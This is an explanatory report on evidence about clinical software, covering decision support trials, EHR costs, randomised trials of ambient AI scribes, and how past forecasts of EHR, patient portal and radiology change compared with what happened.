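Counting successful trials also doesn't show how much care improved, because a trial with enough patients can detect a trivial change. In *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020) measured the improvement by pooling 122 controlled trials, with 1.2 million patients, of tools built into software that clinicians already used. On average, the tools raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval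 4.0 to 7.6). In the typical comparison group, 39.4% of patients received that care, so a typical tool would raise the share to about 45%. The average gain was 8.5 points even when Kwan and colleagues used only the best result from each trial.

Some tools did much better, with gains of 10 to 62 points in the top quarter of trials. Gains were larger in children's care and where few patients were already getting the recommended care, but these two factors explained almost none of the variation. For a new decision support tool that hasn't been trialled, a forecaster should therefore expect a gain of about 6 points, allow roughly a one in four chance of 10 or more, and be sceptical of claims to know in advance which tools will reach 10 points.

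These gains are all changes in what clinicians did. Thirty of the trials also reported what happened to patients, such as whether they reached a target blood pressure or went back to hospital. The median improvement was 0.3 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 1.9. Earlier reviews by Roshanov's group found the same gap between care and outcomes. Decision support improved the process of care in 52% to 64% of trials, depending on the type of care, but improved patients' health in only 15% to 31% of the trials that measured it. For long-term illnesses such as diabetes, *Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management* reported better care in 25 of 48 trials and better patient outcomes in 11 of 36. Most of those outcomes were laboratory values and other indirect measures of illness.

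A gap of this size can appear even when the recommended care works. Suppose a reminder leads clinicians to prescribe a recommended drug to 58 more patients in every 1,000, the average gain. If the drug brings one in 20 of them to a blood pressure target they would otherwise have missed, about three more patients in every 1,000 reach the target, a gain of 0.3 percentage points. The reminder and the drug have both worked, but a trial would need many thousands of patients to detect the difference. A tool's health benefit depends on how strongly the action it recommends affects health, so a small increase in vaccination can improve health more than a large increase in form completion.

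### Electronic records and hospital costs

Supporters of EHRs expected them to save money, and a well-known 2005 RAND Corporation forecast put the national savings very high. *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum* (Dranove, Greenstein and colleagues, 2014) looked for savings in the operating costs of thousands of US hospitals between 1996 and 2009. On average, costs rose slightly after a hospital adopted EHRs.

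The average combined different results in different places. Hospitals' costs rose at first, then fell after three years where local employers used information technology intensively. In other places, hospitals' costs were still higher after six years.

The likely explanation is that the software saves little money until the hospital reorganises work around it. In the first year, a hospital pays for the system and training, and still pays clerks to fetch the many charts that remain on paper. Savings come later, if the hospital closes the file room, stops paying typists to transcribe dictated notes and changes how nurses and pharmacists handle orders. People who understand both the software and the work have to plan these changes, and they are easier to hire in a city with many technology firms.

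Suppose an EHR costs $3 million a year to run and could replace $4 million of clerical work. A hospital that cuts only a quarter of that work is $2 million a year worse off, while one that cuts all of it is $1 million better off.

This evidence is weaker than a randomised trial because hospitals in technology centres may also have better managers or stronger competitors, and either could have lowered their costs. The study covers the years before the HITECH payments, when the software was less mature, and it measures hospitals' own costs, not what insurers and patients spent. Still, it gives forecasters reason not to treat a disappointing first year as final. It also gives them reason not to assume that savings will arrive with time, since for many hospitals they hadn't arrived after six years.

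### Randomised trials of ambient scribes

Most US hospitals reported using ambient scribes in 2025, the year the first randomised trials came out. One of these trials, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025), assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to one of three groups for two months. One group had Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another had Nabla, a competing scribe, and the third wrote notes as usual.

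Physicians used DAX in 33.5% of their visits and Nabla in 29.5%. Those with Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing each note than the usual-care group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Those with DAX spent 1.7% less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two confidence intervals overlap a great deal, so the trial doesn't show that Nabla is the better product. Because the averages include the many visits in which physicians left the scribe off, they are a good measure of what happens when a health system offers a scribe but a poor measure of what the scribe can do.

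Physicians' self-reported task load, on a scale from 0 to 400, fell by 39.9 points with DAX and 31.7 with Nabla relative to usual care, though the Nabla result narrowly missed statistical significance. Oddly, the larger improvement came with DAX, which saved no measurable time. Writing a note from a draft may take less mental effort even when it takes just as long. Physicians may also have given more favourable answers because they knew they were using a tool meant to help them. The trial can't separate these explanations, and Lukac and colleagues say the findings on well-being need confirmation in larger trials.

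When asked how often the notes contained clinically significant inaccuracies, physicians gave average answers close to "occasionally" for both products. They reported one mild adverse event in roughly 15,000 visits with a scribe. That is reassuring, but these reports would miss any errors that went unnoticed.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) covers the other trial, at the University of Wisconsin. The researchers gave 66 clinicians a scribe from the company Abridge in three waves, in random order, so clinicians who were still waiting served as the comparison group. Clinicians with the scribe used it for a median of 71% of their notes, more than twice the share at UCLA. Selection probably explains much of the difference, because clinicians who joined had to be willing to use the scribe, complete the training, own an Apple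 device and see at least 20 patients a week.

The Wisconsin clinicians saved about 0.34 hours (20 minutes) of note-writing per eight-hour day. This estimate excludes the most extreme 0.5% of readings, which resulted from how the researchers converted the data to a standard day. Work outside clinic hours also seemed to fall, but the effect lost statistical significance when the researchers removed the top 3% of readings. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Trial Finds Ambient AI Notetaking Reduces Healthcare Practitioner Burnout* reported a saving of 30 minutes a day on notes.

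Burnout scores fell in the Wisconsin trial, but professional fulfilment, the other main outcome, did not change significantly, according to a summary by the medical news site Consultant360. The raw share of clinicians with high fulfilment rose from 25.8% before the scribe to 41.5% with it, which would look like a large success on its own.

The Wisconsin team also had a language model rate almost 8,000 notes. The average scores were 4.4 for accuracy and 4.0 for how well the notes brought information together, on what appears to be a five-point scale. A language model may miss errors that another language model makes, and a few notes could be dangerous even if the average is high. Afshar and Baumann also point out that the vendor can change the software without notice, so the scribe in week 15 may not be the one that clinicians tested in week 2.

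In *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), 160 volunteers at Duke University tried two products in random order. One product saved 3.2 minutes a day more than the other. Reported burnout fell with both, but the trial had no usual-care group, so it can't show how much of that fall the scribes caused. Both products had little effect on "pajama time", the hours clinicians spend on records in the evening, and they did not differ meaningfully on this measure.

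A 2026 review, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, counted 13 studies of scribes and rated the UCLA and Wisconsin trials as the best evidence. Its pooled estimate of time saved was too imprecise to rule out either a substantial saving or extra work. The prediction interval for burnout, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, included the possibility of no improvement, so a hospital that installs a scribe can't count on reducing burnout.

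### Why other reports show larger gains

Studies with weaker controls have usually been more favourable. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six health systems and found that the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. The clinicians also reported spending 0.9 fewer hours a week on after-hours notes, according to the urgent care journal JUCM. At Jefferson Health in Philadelphia, clinicians with AI scribes completed their charts up to 39% faster and cut "pajama time", their after-hours work on records, by up to 16.6%, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health*. In simulated primary care visits, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that the scribes cut documentation time by 69.1%.

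Part of the difference is that documentation time changes even without a scribe. In the UCLA trial, physicians using Nabla cut their time per note by 41 seconds, but physicians in the usual-care group cut theirs by 18 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. In a before-and-after study, all 41 seconds would have looked like Nabla's effect, but the difference between the two groups was only 23 seconds.

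The largest study of scribes so far shows that the error can go in either direction. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who got access to a scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five US academic health systems between 2023 and 2025. It used difference-in-differences, as researchers had for the HITECH payments, and adjusted for the number of visits. Times are per eight hours of scheduled patient care, and "before" and "after" mean before and after the first clinician at each organisation got a scribe.

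| Measure | With scribe access, before → after | Without access, before → after | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time in the EHR | 7.36 → 6.77 hours | 7.03 → 6.87 hours | 13.4 minutes less |
| Time on documentation | 2.68 → 2.57 hours | 2.55 → 2.66 hours | 16.0 minutes less |
| Work outside scheduled hours | 3.53 → 3.28 hours | 3.53 → 3.50 hours | No significant change |
| Visits per week | 28.2 → 26.8 | 26.3 → 24.5 | 0.49 more |

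Looking only at the clinicians with scribes would have suggested a saving of 35 minutes of EHR time, more than two and a half times the adjusted estimate. It would also have suggested a saving of less than 7 minutes of documentation time, less than half of the effect, because documentation time was rising for clinicians without scribes.

Another source of error is that clinicians at four of the five systems chose whether to have a scribe. Those who volunteer may be unusually good with new software, or may sign up when their paperwork is at its worst and would have eased anyway. Rotenstein and colleagues compared each clinician's change over time, which removes fixed differences between people but not the effect of when they signed up. Randomisation removes both problems within a trial. But results from willing clinicians in Wisconsin may not apply to unwilling ones elsewhere, so even the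 trials may overstate what a scribe would do for a whole workforce.

Novelty probably contributes too. A clinician who has had a scribe for 30 days has had time to enjoy it but perhaps not to tire of correcting it. The benefit could also grow as people get faster with practice, and a two-month trial would miss that as well.

Finally, researchers and hospitals can choose among many measures. The time until a chart is complete can fall by 39% with little reduction in work, because it includes the hours an unfinished note spends waiting. If a clinician used to finish notes after dinner and now finishes them before leaving the clinic, charts close several hours sooner even if each note still takes six minutes. "Up to" 39% is also the best result, not the average. Many studies emphasise "high users", who save the most, but *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* notes that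 this term has no standard definition. Most studies set the threshold at using the tool for between 60% and 70% of notes. Rotenstein and colleagues set theirs at half of visits, and clinicians above it saved 27.3 minutes of documentation instead of 16.0.

Those frequent users made up 32% of the clinicians with access, according to *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, a press release from Mass General Brigham, one of the five systems. The total includes 452 clinicians whose use nobody could measure, and excluding them raises the share to 43%.

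News reports can introduce much larger errors. The headline of Shroff (2026), *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes reduce clinician documentation time by 16 minutes*, gives the saving as 16 minutes "per encounter", but the study found 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours. At 16 minutes per encounter, a clinician with 20 patients a day would save more than five hours daily, about twice as long as the clinicians in the study had been spending on documentation.

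### From seconds per note to hours per week

To compare these results, suppose a full-time clinician works four eight-hour clinic days and sees 80 patients a week. The UCLA comparison gives a saving of 23 seconds per note for Nabla, so

23 seconds × 80 notes = 1,840 seconds ≈ 31 minutes a week

The other results convert in the same way.

| Result | Saving as measured | Hours a week for this clinician |
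|---|---|---|
| UCLA trial, Nabla | 23 seconds per note | 0.5 |
| Five health systems, everyone with access | 16.0 minutes per 8 scheduled hours | 1.1 |
| Wisconsin trial | 0.34 hours per 8-hour day | 1.4 |
| Five health systems, scribe used in at least half of visits | 27.3 minutes per 8 scheduled hours | 1.8 |

Much of the spread in results probably reflects how often clinicians used the scribe. If the whole Nabla saving came from the 29.5% of visits in which physicians used it, each of those notes took 78 seconds less. At that rate, using the scribe at every visit would save the full-time clinician 1.7 hours a week, close to the result for frequent users. This estimate is optimistic, since physicians presumably used the scribe where they expected it to help most.

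Few of the clinicians in these studies worked such full weeks. The UCLA physicians averaged about 34 visits a week, so they saved closer to 13 minutes. The saving can be considerable for clinicians with more paperwork. Before they had scribes, primary care clinicians in the five systems spent about an hour in the EHR for every hour of patient care, according to NEJM Clinician. Access to a scribe reduced their EHR time by 25 minutes per eight scheduled hours, which Rotenstein called "actually a big deal", according to TechTarget.

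Some of the saved time seems to go into extra visits. The average clinician with access in the five systems had about 28 visits a week. If each visit lasts half an hour, that makes 14 scheduled hours, in which the scribe saves about 23 minutes of EHR time. The estimated half an extra visit a week would take about 15 of those minutes. The confidence interval, 0.17 to 0.81 extra visits a week, is consistent with anything from about a fifth of the saved time to all of it. Managers would not have seen more patients coming in, because visits fell in both groups. The estimated gain means that they fell less among clinicians with scribes.

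The evidence that clinicians get more rest is weaker. The Wisconsin trial found a reduction in work outside clinic hours, but its statistical significance depended on the most extreme readings. The five-system study found no significant reduction in its main analysis, though some of its alternative analyses did. Rotenstein, quoted in Becker's ASC's *AI scribes underdeliver on cutting down after hours charting*, says clinicians probably spend the saved time on messages, chart review, contact with colleagues and similar tasks. Her data suggest that most of it doesn't go to computer tasks. Documentation time fell by 16.0 minutes and total EHR time by 13.4, so on average less than three minutes went to other EHR work.

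The remaining time may go to patients, which EHR logs can't record. In interviews after the Wisconsin trial, clinicians said they could concentrate more on the patient, and patients described them as more attentive. The team interviewed 10 clinicians and 20 of the 856 patients it invited, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. Better attention could still explain why clinicians with scribes report less burnout than we would expect from the minutes saved alone.

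Clinics may also need to reorganise before they can use the time, as hospitals did with EHRs. A saving of 16 minutes over 20 appointments is 48 seconds per appointment, which is too little to fit in another patient. To add a visit, the clinic has to shorten appointments and rebuild its schedule. No trial has yet tested a scribe together with a new schedule, so the present results may understate how much scribes could eventually increase the number of visits. Better models should also help, because clinicians would have less to correct. The possible saving is limited by the time spent on documentation, which had been 2.68 hours per eight scheduled hours for clinicians with access. A scribe that halved this would save about 80 minutes, five times the current effect, but would not reduce the rest of their EHR work.

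### Billing and total cost

In the five-system study, access to a scribe was associated with an extra $167 a month in revenue per clinician, at Medicare's prices. Half an extra visit a week is about 2.1 visits a month, so the added revenue is about $79 per extra visit. Medicare pays at least that much for most ordinary office visits, so the extra visits alone could account for the added revenue. There is no sign in the estimate that clinicians charged more per visit, though it is too imprecise to rule that out. A hospital that pays more than $167 a month for each clinician's scribe would need some other benefit to break even.

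A separate study at the University of California, San Francisco, *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, did find higher productivity and revenue among physicians with AI scribes. It measured productivity in relative value units, the points Medicare assigns to each service to set its price. These can rise because a physician does more, or because a fuller note supports a higher-priced code for the same visit. UCSF says further studies must determine which explains the increase, and that the physicians were early volunteers from one health system.

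The Wisconsin trial gives some evidence that scribes affect coding. Professional coders scored 6,110 notes from 0 to 10 on how well the diagnosis codes matched what the note recorded. Notes written with the scribe averaged 6.87, and the others averaged 5.94. More accurate codes could raise or lower a bill, but hospitals have a stronger interest in finding diagnoses they forgot to charge for than ones they charged for by mistake.

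Wisconsin's clearest saving came from replacing human assistants with the software scribe. Before the change, 250 of its clinicians had an assistant who wrote their notes remotely. Now 35 do, and the service costs $4.4 million less, a saving of about $20,000 for each clinician who gave it up. The health system stopped paying for the work that the software replaced, as the hospitals with falling EHR costs had presumably done. A hospital whose physicians type their own notes can't save money this way.

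None of these studies measured total spending on health care. Insurers and patients pay for the additional visits, which may be worth the money if people had been waiting for appointments. They also pay more when a better note puts the same visit in a higher price band. A scribe can therefore be profitable for the hospital that buys it and still make care more expensive overall.

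## Past forecasts compared with what happened

Researchers, government economists and one of the best-known scientists in AI have made forecasts with specific dates about computers in medicine, and most of those dates have passed. Whether a forecast was right can depend on the definition of an electronic health record (EHR). In 2014, 83% of US office-based physicians had some kind of EHR, but only 51% had one that met the definition of a basic EHR.

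Official targets were far too optimistic. In 1991 the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, called for paperless records within ten years. In 2004 President Bush set a goal of nationwide electronic health records by 2014. In a 2006 paper, Ford and colleagues examined whether the 2014 target was realistic.

### A curve through three yearly figures

Ford's team studied practices with ten or fewer physicians, which they expected to be the last to adopt. They took one survey figure each for 2001 and 2002 and averaged four surveys to get 18.3% for 2003. They then used a spreadsheet to find the values of p and q in the Bass model that best fit all three figures. The resulting curve levelled off around 2024, with 90% of physicians in small practices using EHRs. A conservative version gave 87% and an optimistic one 95%.

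They correctly concluded that adoption would not be universal by 2014. Adoption then came earlier than their long-range forecast. ONC's figures show that 87% of all office-based physicians had some kind of EHR in 2016 and 90% did in 2018, six years ahead of the main forecast. The share was 95% in 2024. Small practices probably adopted later than average, so the error for them may have been smaller. "Any EHR" is the natural definition to use here because the 18.3% for 2003 is close to ONC's 21% for 2004.

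The forecast depended on conditions staying the same, and the HITECH Act changed them. Ford and his co-authors had warned that adoption might come in leaps if outside pressure increased. But they thought such pressure alone was unlikely to produce full adoption by 2014, and they put more hope in training physicians and in physicians' influence on one another.

In 2009 Ford and three co-authors refitted the model using 13 studies from 2001 to 2008. According to *Forecasting the Use of Electronic Health Records* (Blavin and Buntin, 2013), they predicted that 47% of physicians in small practices would have an EHR by 2014. That was 36 percentage points below the share of all physicians who had any EHR in 2014, but only four points below the share who had a basic one.

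### What half a percentage point can do

Fits of this kind are fragile even if no new law interferes. Suppose surveys find that 10%, 14% and 18.5% of practices have a product in years 1, 2 and 3, and that every practice will eventually adopt it. In the Bass equation, the growth in a period divided by the share that had not yet adopted equals p + qF. The three surveys therefore give two equations:

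4 / 90 = 0.0444 = p + 0.10q

4.5 / 86 = 0.0523 = p + 0.14q

Subtracting the first from the second gives 0.0079 = 0.04q, so q is about 0.20 and p is about 0.025. Applying the equation year by year gives a forecast of 80% for year 14, which is 11 years after the last survey, the same gap as between 2003 and 2014. The table shows the same calculation with a slightly different third survey.

| Third survey | p | q | Forecast for year 14 |
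|---|---|---|---|
| 18.0% | 0.039 | 0.05 | 58% |
| 18.5% | 0.025 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 19.0% | 0.010 | 0.34 | 94% |

An error of half a point in one survey can move the forecast by about 20 points. The estimate of q depends on how much faster adoption grew in the second interval than in the first, and with early data that difference is tiny. Real surveys disagree by much more than half a point. The four that Ford's team averaged for 2003 had a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

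To allow for this, the team raised all three yearly figures for the optimistic forecast and lowered all three for the conservative one. They didn't test a case where one year's figure was too high and the next too low, which can distort the forecast more because it changes the apparent acceleration. Their range of 87% to 95% was therefore probably too narrow.

A year before Ford's first paper, Anthony Bower, an economist at the US research organisation RAND, had rejected this method in *The Diffusion and Value of Healthcare Information Technology* (2005). He considered extrapolation from early adoption figures unreliable, so he used a reference class, a set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. His cases came from a survey of 318 US firms about when they had adopted 19 information technologies, including e-mail, spreadsheets and mainframe computers.

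In that survey, technologies tended to reach more firms if they were simple, widely useful and compatible with existing work. They spread faster if they were single devices and if their value didn't depend on other organisations having them. EHRs are complicated systems that are more useful when other hospitals have them, so Bower expected slow growth to a high but incomplete level. He chose large relational databases as the closest match.

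Bower also thought it might be unrealistic to expect every potential adopter to get an EHR without government intervention. The government did intervene, so near-universal adoption doesn't show that he was wrong. A weakness of his method was that he had to judge which past technology was most like EHRs. If he had judged them to be more like e-mail, which eventually reached all the firms, he would have forecast a higher ceiling on adoption.

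### Two forecasts that allowed for the payments

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) gives the US Congress cost estimates for proposed laws. CBO (2009) analysed how the HITECH Act would affect federal spending, which depended partly on how many physicians and hospitals would qualify for payments. According to Blavin and Buntin, CBO predicted that 85% of physicians would have adopted EHRs by 2014 with the payments and 40% without them. For 2019, it predicted 90% with the payments and 65% without them.

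CBO's forecast of 85% probably used a stricter definition than "any EHR", so its closeness to the 83% of physicians who had any EHR in 2014 is weak evidence that it was accurate. A congressional summary quoted by the Health Policy Institute of Ohio (2009) gives CBO's ten-year forecast as about 90% of doctors and 70% of hospitals using "comprehensive" records. CBO also reported that 12% of doctors had adopted health IT as of 2006, according to a news article posted by PNHP, a physicians' campaign group. That is closer to ONC's 2006 figure for a basic EHR (11%) than to its figure for any EHR (29%).

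CBO's forecast of 40% for 2014 without payments also suggests that it used a stricter definition of an EHR. By the loosest definition, 42% of physicians already had one in 2008, so the forecast would have meant no growth in six years. If CBO meant something like a basic EHR, its 85% forecast was 34 points too high.

CBO's two forecasts imply that the payments would add 45 points to adoption by 2014. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the law, but the studies of physicians found an effect of 7 points at most, and even that could have been due to chance. CBO therefore probably overestimated the effect of the payments, even if its forecast of total adoption was about right.

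CBO was probably too pessimistic about hospital adoption. It expected about 70% of hospitals to have comprehensive electronic health records (EHRs) by 2019, but 98% already had a basic EHR in 2018. The comparison is imperfect because a comprehensive EHR has to do more than a basic one.

The second forecast came from 18 experts who met near Washington in November 2010, after the law had passed but before the first payments. Blavin and Buntin, who organised the study, gave them recent survey results and asked each for anonymous estimates. The experts discussed the results and a government forecasting model, then answered again on the second day. They lowered their average forecasts of meaningful use in every group. For primary care physicians in small practices, the 2014 forecast fell from 43% to 37%.

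On the second day they also forecast the share of physicians who would have at least a basic EHR. For 2014 the averages were 73% for primary care physicians in large practices, 50% for those in small practices and 49% for other specialists. Weighting these by the number of physicians in each group, in thousands, gives

(43 × 73% + 226 × 50% + 221 × 49%) / 490 ≈ 52%

The actual figure was 51%. The same calculation for 2012 gives 36%, compared with an actual 40%.

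| Forecast for 2014 | Population | Predicted | Error against any EHR (83%) | Error against certified EHR (74%) | Error against basic EHR (51%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford's 2009 refit | Physicians in small practices | 47% | −36 | −27 | −4 |
| CBO, with payments | All physicians | 85% | +2 | +11 | +34 |
| Expert panel, 2010 | All office-based physicians | 52% | −31 | −22 | +1 |

The experts had the advantage of forecasting only four years ahead and knowing about the payments. Blavin and Buntin also gave them the same definition of a basic EHR as the survey that later measured actual adoption. Luck may have helped too, because the experts disagreed widely, and the average of scattered guesses can be right even when most of them are wrong. For small primary care practices in 2014, individual forecasts ranged from 15% to 80%.

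### Patients' use of online records

Ford, Hesse and Huerta (2016), in *Personal Health Record Use in the United States*, used the Bass model to forecast patients' use of personal health records. Their data came from a national survey that asked whether people had kept track of health information online and communicated with a doctor's office online in the past year. The share who had done both was 5.2% in 2008, 9.8% in 2011 and 17.2% in 2013. They predicted that more than 75% would be using such records by 2020, and concluded that use would exceed the government's targets even without incentives.

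*Individuals’ Access and Use of Patient Portals and Smartphone Health Apps, 2024* (Richwine, 2025) reports results from later rounds of the same survey. These rounds asked whether people had been offered online access to their medical records, usually through a website or app called a patient portal, and had used it at least once in the past year.

| Year | Offered access | Offered access and used it |
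|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 42% | 25% |
| 2017 | 52% | 27% |
| 2018 | 51% | 30% |
| 2019 | 58% | 37% |
| 2020 | 59% | 38% |
| 2022 | 73% | 57% |
| 2024 | 77% | 65% |

By this measure the forecast for 2020 was at least 37 points too high, and use had still not reached 75% four years later. The difference between the two measures is unlikely to explain much of the error. The later survey may have missed people who kept health information only on an unrelated website, but it also counted anyone who opened a portal once, even if they did not do both of the things online that Ford's measure required.

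The paper's curves also don't support its headline. The paper fitted the three survey figures three times, each time assuming a different year in which the technology first became available. Putting the published coefficients back into the Bass model gives the forecasts below.

| Assumed first year | Fitted value for 2013 | Forecast for 2020 | Forecast for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 17.2% | 59% | 81% |
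| 2004 | 16.8% | 52% | 73% |
| 2007 | 16.4% | 39% | 52% |

The preferred forecast was the 2004 curve, which doesn't reach 75% until about 2025. The table also shows that the early data did little to narrow the later forecasts. All three curves came within one percentage point of the survey result for 2013, but their forecasts for 2024 differ by up to 29 points. The preferred curve was 14 points too high for 2020 but only 8 points too high for 2024.

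Use rose by 13 points in the six years to 2020 and then by 19 points in the next two, so no smooth curve would have matched it very well. Richwine suggests that the pandemic increased demand for online access and that new federal rules made it easier for patients to get their records through apps. Among people who had been offered access, the share whose clinician had encouraged them to use it also rose, from 79% in 2020 to 89% in 2024.

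Patients also couldn't use a portal unless they were offered one, and only 59% were in 2020, so use could not have reached 75%. Among those with an offer, about 64% used the portal in 2020 and 84% in 2024. A forecaster could have avoided much of the error by projecting offers separately, because offers limited use and depended on hospitals, medical practices and insurers.

Ford and his co-authors' forecast was much too high, but they were right to criticize the official targets as low. One target required only 5% of a provider's patients to send messages through a portal by 2014, and the next raised this to 10%.

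### Order entry and fully electronic hospitals

In *Predicting computerized physician order entry system adoption in US hospitals*, Ford, McAlearney and colleagues (2008) forecast adoption using data on urban hospitals from 2002 to 2004. They counted a hospital as an adopter only if clinicians entered at least 75% of medication orders by computer. They expected adoption to take at least 20 years to reach 50%, and their best estimate was that it would not reach 80% until 2029.

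The forecast depended heavily on the assumption made about hospitals that hadn't answered the survey. Counting all of them as non-adopters turned the curve into a nearly straight line that reached only 20% by 2038.

Hospitals adopted electronic medication orders much faster than forecast. At least 76% had them by 2014 and at least 98% by 2018, judging by the share with a basic EHR. Some of these hospitals would have failed the stricter test of entering 75% of orders electronically, so the size of the forecast's error is uncertain. But the forecast could be right only if the gap between having the function and using it were very large. The forecast relied on data from 2002 to 2004, which could not reflect the later meaningful use rules that made order entry a condition of payment.

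Kharrazi, Gonzalez and colleagues (2018), in *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*, looked further ahead. They used a scale from 0 to 7 devised by HIMSS, an association for health IT professionals. Clinicians can enter orders by computer at Stage 4, and by Stage 7 the hospital uses no paper charts and can readily share records with other organisations that treat the patient. The share of hospitals at Stage 4 or above rose from about 6% in 2008 to 68% in 2014.

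Kharrazi's team used data from 2006 to 2014 to forecast that most hospitals would not reach HIMSS Stage 7 before 2035. It is too early to judge the forecast, but progress on one requirement has been slow. In 2023, only about 43% of hospitals routinely exchanged records in all four of the ways surveyors asked about. HIMSS has also revised its criteria since 2014, so a hospital at Stage 7 in 2035 may have met different requirements from those the team had in mind.

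Kharrazi and colleagues assumed no new incentives and no dramatic technical advance, and they named effective AI as an example of an advance that would change the curves. Most hospitals had generative AI by 2025, so that assumption has probably failed. Hospitals may still not reach Stage 7 early, because an ambient scribe that writes notes can't make a neighbouring hospital share its records. If most hospitals do reach it before 2035, Kharrazi and colleagues could reasonably reply that their forecast assumed no such AI.

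Their model fitted the past data well, accounting for about 91% of the variation (adjusted R-squared of 0.91). This is weak evidence about Stage 7 because very few hospitals had reached it by 2014, and a model that fits thousands of hospitals moving through the early stages can still be badly wrong about the last one.

### RAND's $81 billion

In 2005 RAND researchers estimated that widespread adoption of health IT could eventually save the United States more than $81 billion a year. They expected hospitals and practices to work more efficiently, for example by shortening hospital stays and reducing administration, and to make fewer medication errors. The Obama administration later cited the $81 billion figure in support of the HITECH Act.

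CBO disputed the estimate in 2008, before Congress passed the law. It questioned about $77 billion of the savings, RAND's figure for efficiency alone, according to KFF Health News' *CBO Finds Health Information Technology Unlikely To Generate Significant Savings*. CBO's director, Peter Orszag, said health IT by itself was "generally not sufficient" to reduce costs. Richard Hillestad, who led the RAND study, replied that the estimate might be conservative because it left out benefits such as more efficient billing.

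RAND returned to the question in *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise of Health Information* (2013), where Arthur Kellermann and Spencer Jones found that the promised savings had not arrived. They blamed slow adoption, systems that were hard to use and couldn't exchange data, and providers that had not reorganised their work. They also noted that annual US health spending had risen by $800 billion since the original study.

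The rise in spending doesn't show whether the estimate was wrong, because spending also depends on prices, new treatments, and the size and age of the population. Annual spending would have risen by the same $800 billion if health IT had saved nothing, or if it had saved the full $81 billion and spending would otherwise have risen by $881 billion.

Even a real saving of that size would have been hard to detect. Spending rose by $800 billion over seven years, or about $114 billion a year, so $81 billion is less than nine months of average growth. Many things could delay spending from reaching a given level by that long.

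The earlier finding that hospitals' operating costs rose slightly after they adopted EHRs is better evidence against the RAND estimate, though it covers only hospitals' own costs up to 2009.

The estimate also depended on widespread adoption, and in 2012 only 44% of hospitals and 40% of physicians had a basic EHR. Kellermann and Jones could therefore fairly say that it had not yet been tested. That defence is weaker now that nearly all hospitals and most physicians have certified records. The remaining condition is that providers reorganise their work, but RAND set no date for this and no measure of how much was enough. Defenders of the $81 billion figure can always say that hospitals have not reorganised enough, which makes the estimate very hard to refute.

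Bower, who worked on the same RAND project, warned in 2005 that adoption doesn't necessarily raise productivity and that gains can take a decade or more. He noted that telecommunications and securities trading had benefited greatly from information technology, while hotels and retail banks had invested in it without seeing the benefits. More than half of hotel staff were cleaners and janitors, whose work computers hardly affected, and hospitals have many similar jobs. Policymakers paid more attention to the $81 billion estimate than to this warning.

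### Hinton and the radiologists

The best-known forecast about medical AI came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who said at a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or possibly ten, and both periods have now passed.

Demand for radiologists has grown. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that US diagnostic radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year, 4% more than in 2024. Radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, although it used more than 250 AI models, many of them in radiology.

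Hinton was much closer to the truth about the technology. In the 2025 hospital survey, 55% of US hospitals used AI to help read images. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women, radiologists supported by AI found 29% more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it, with 44% fewer readings. The final results, published in January 2026, showed that women in the AI group were no more likely to develop a cancer between screening rounds. The older mammography software never produced results like these in ordinary practice.

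These results show how AI can greatly reduce one part of the work without reducing the number of jobs. AI could save a second reading in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram, but most US mammograms get only one reading. Radiologists also advise other physicians, supervise examinations and perform procedures. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images.

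If AI halved that 36%, each scan would take 18% less of a radiologist's time overall, assuming the other work stayed the same. A hospital would then need fewer radiologists only if the number of scans grew by less than about 22% (1 / 0.82 ≈ 1.22). Cheaper and faster readings may lead physicians to order more scans.

Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about timing but not direction. He may prove right about direction, especially if insurers and regulators accept readings that no physician has checked. But his advice was about training, where timing matters a great deal because US radiologists train for at least five years after medical school. About 1,000 start each year. If programmes had stopped recruiting in 2017, the country would have had roughly 5,000 fewer radiologists by 2026,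 during a shortage.

### The errors by type

Some of these forecasts went wrong in more than one way, so the table lists each under its main problem.

| Main problem | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | More than 75% of people using online health records by 2020 (2016) | 38% used a portal in 2020 and 65% in 2024 |
| Policy change | 90% of physicians in small practices with EHRs around 2024 (2006) | 90% of all physicians had any EHR by 2018 |
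| Policy change | 47% of physicians in small practices with EHRs by 2014 (2009) | 83% of all physicians had any EHR, and 51% had a basic one |
| Policy change | 80% of urban hospitals with full order entry no earlier than 2029 (2008) | At least 76% of all hospitals had electronic medication orders by 2014 |
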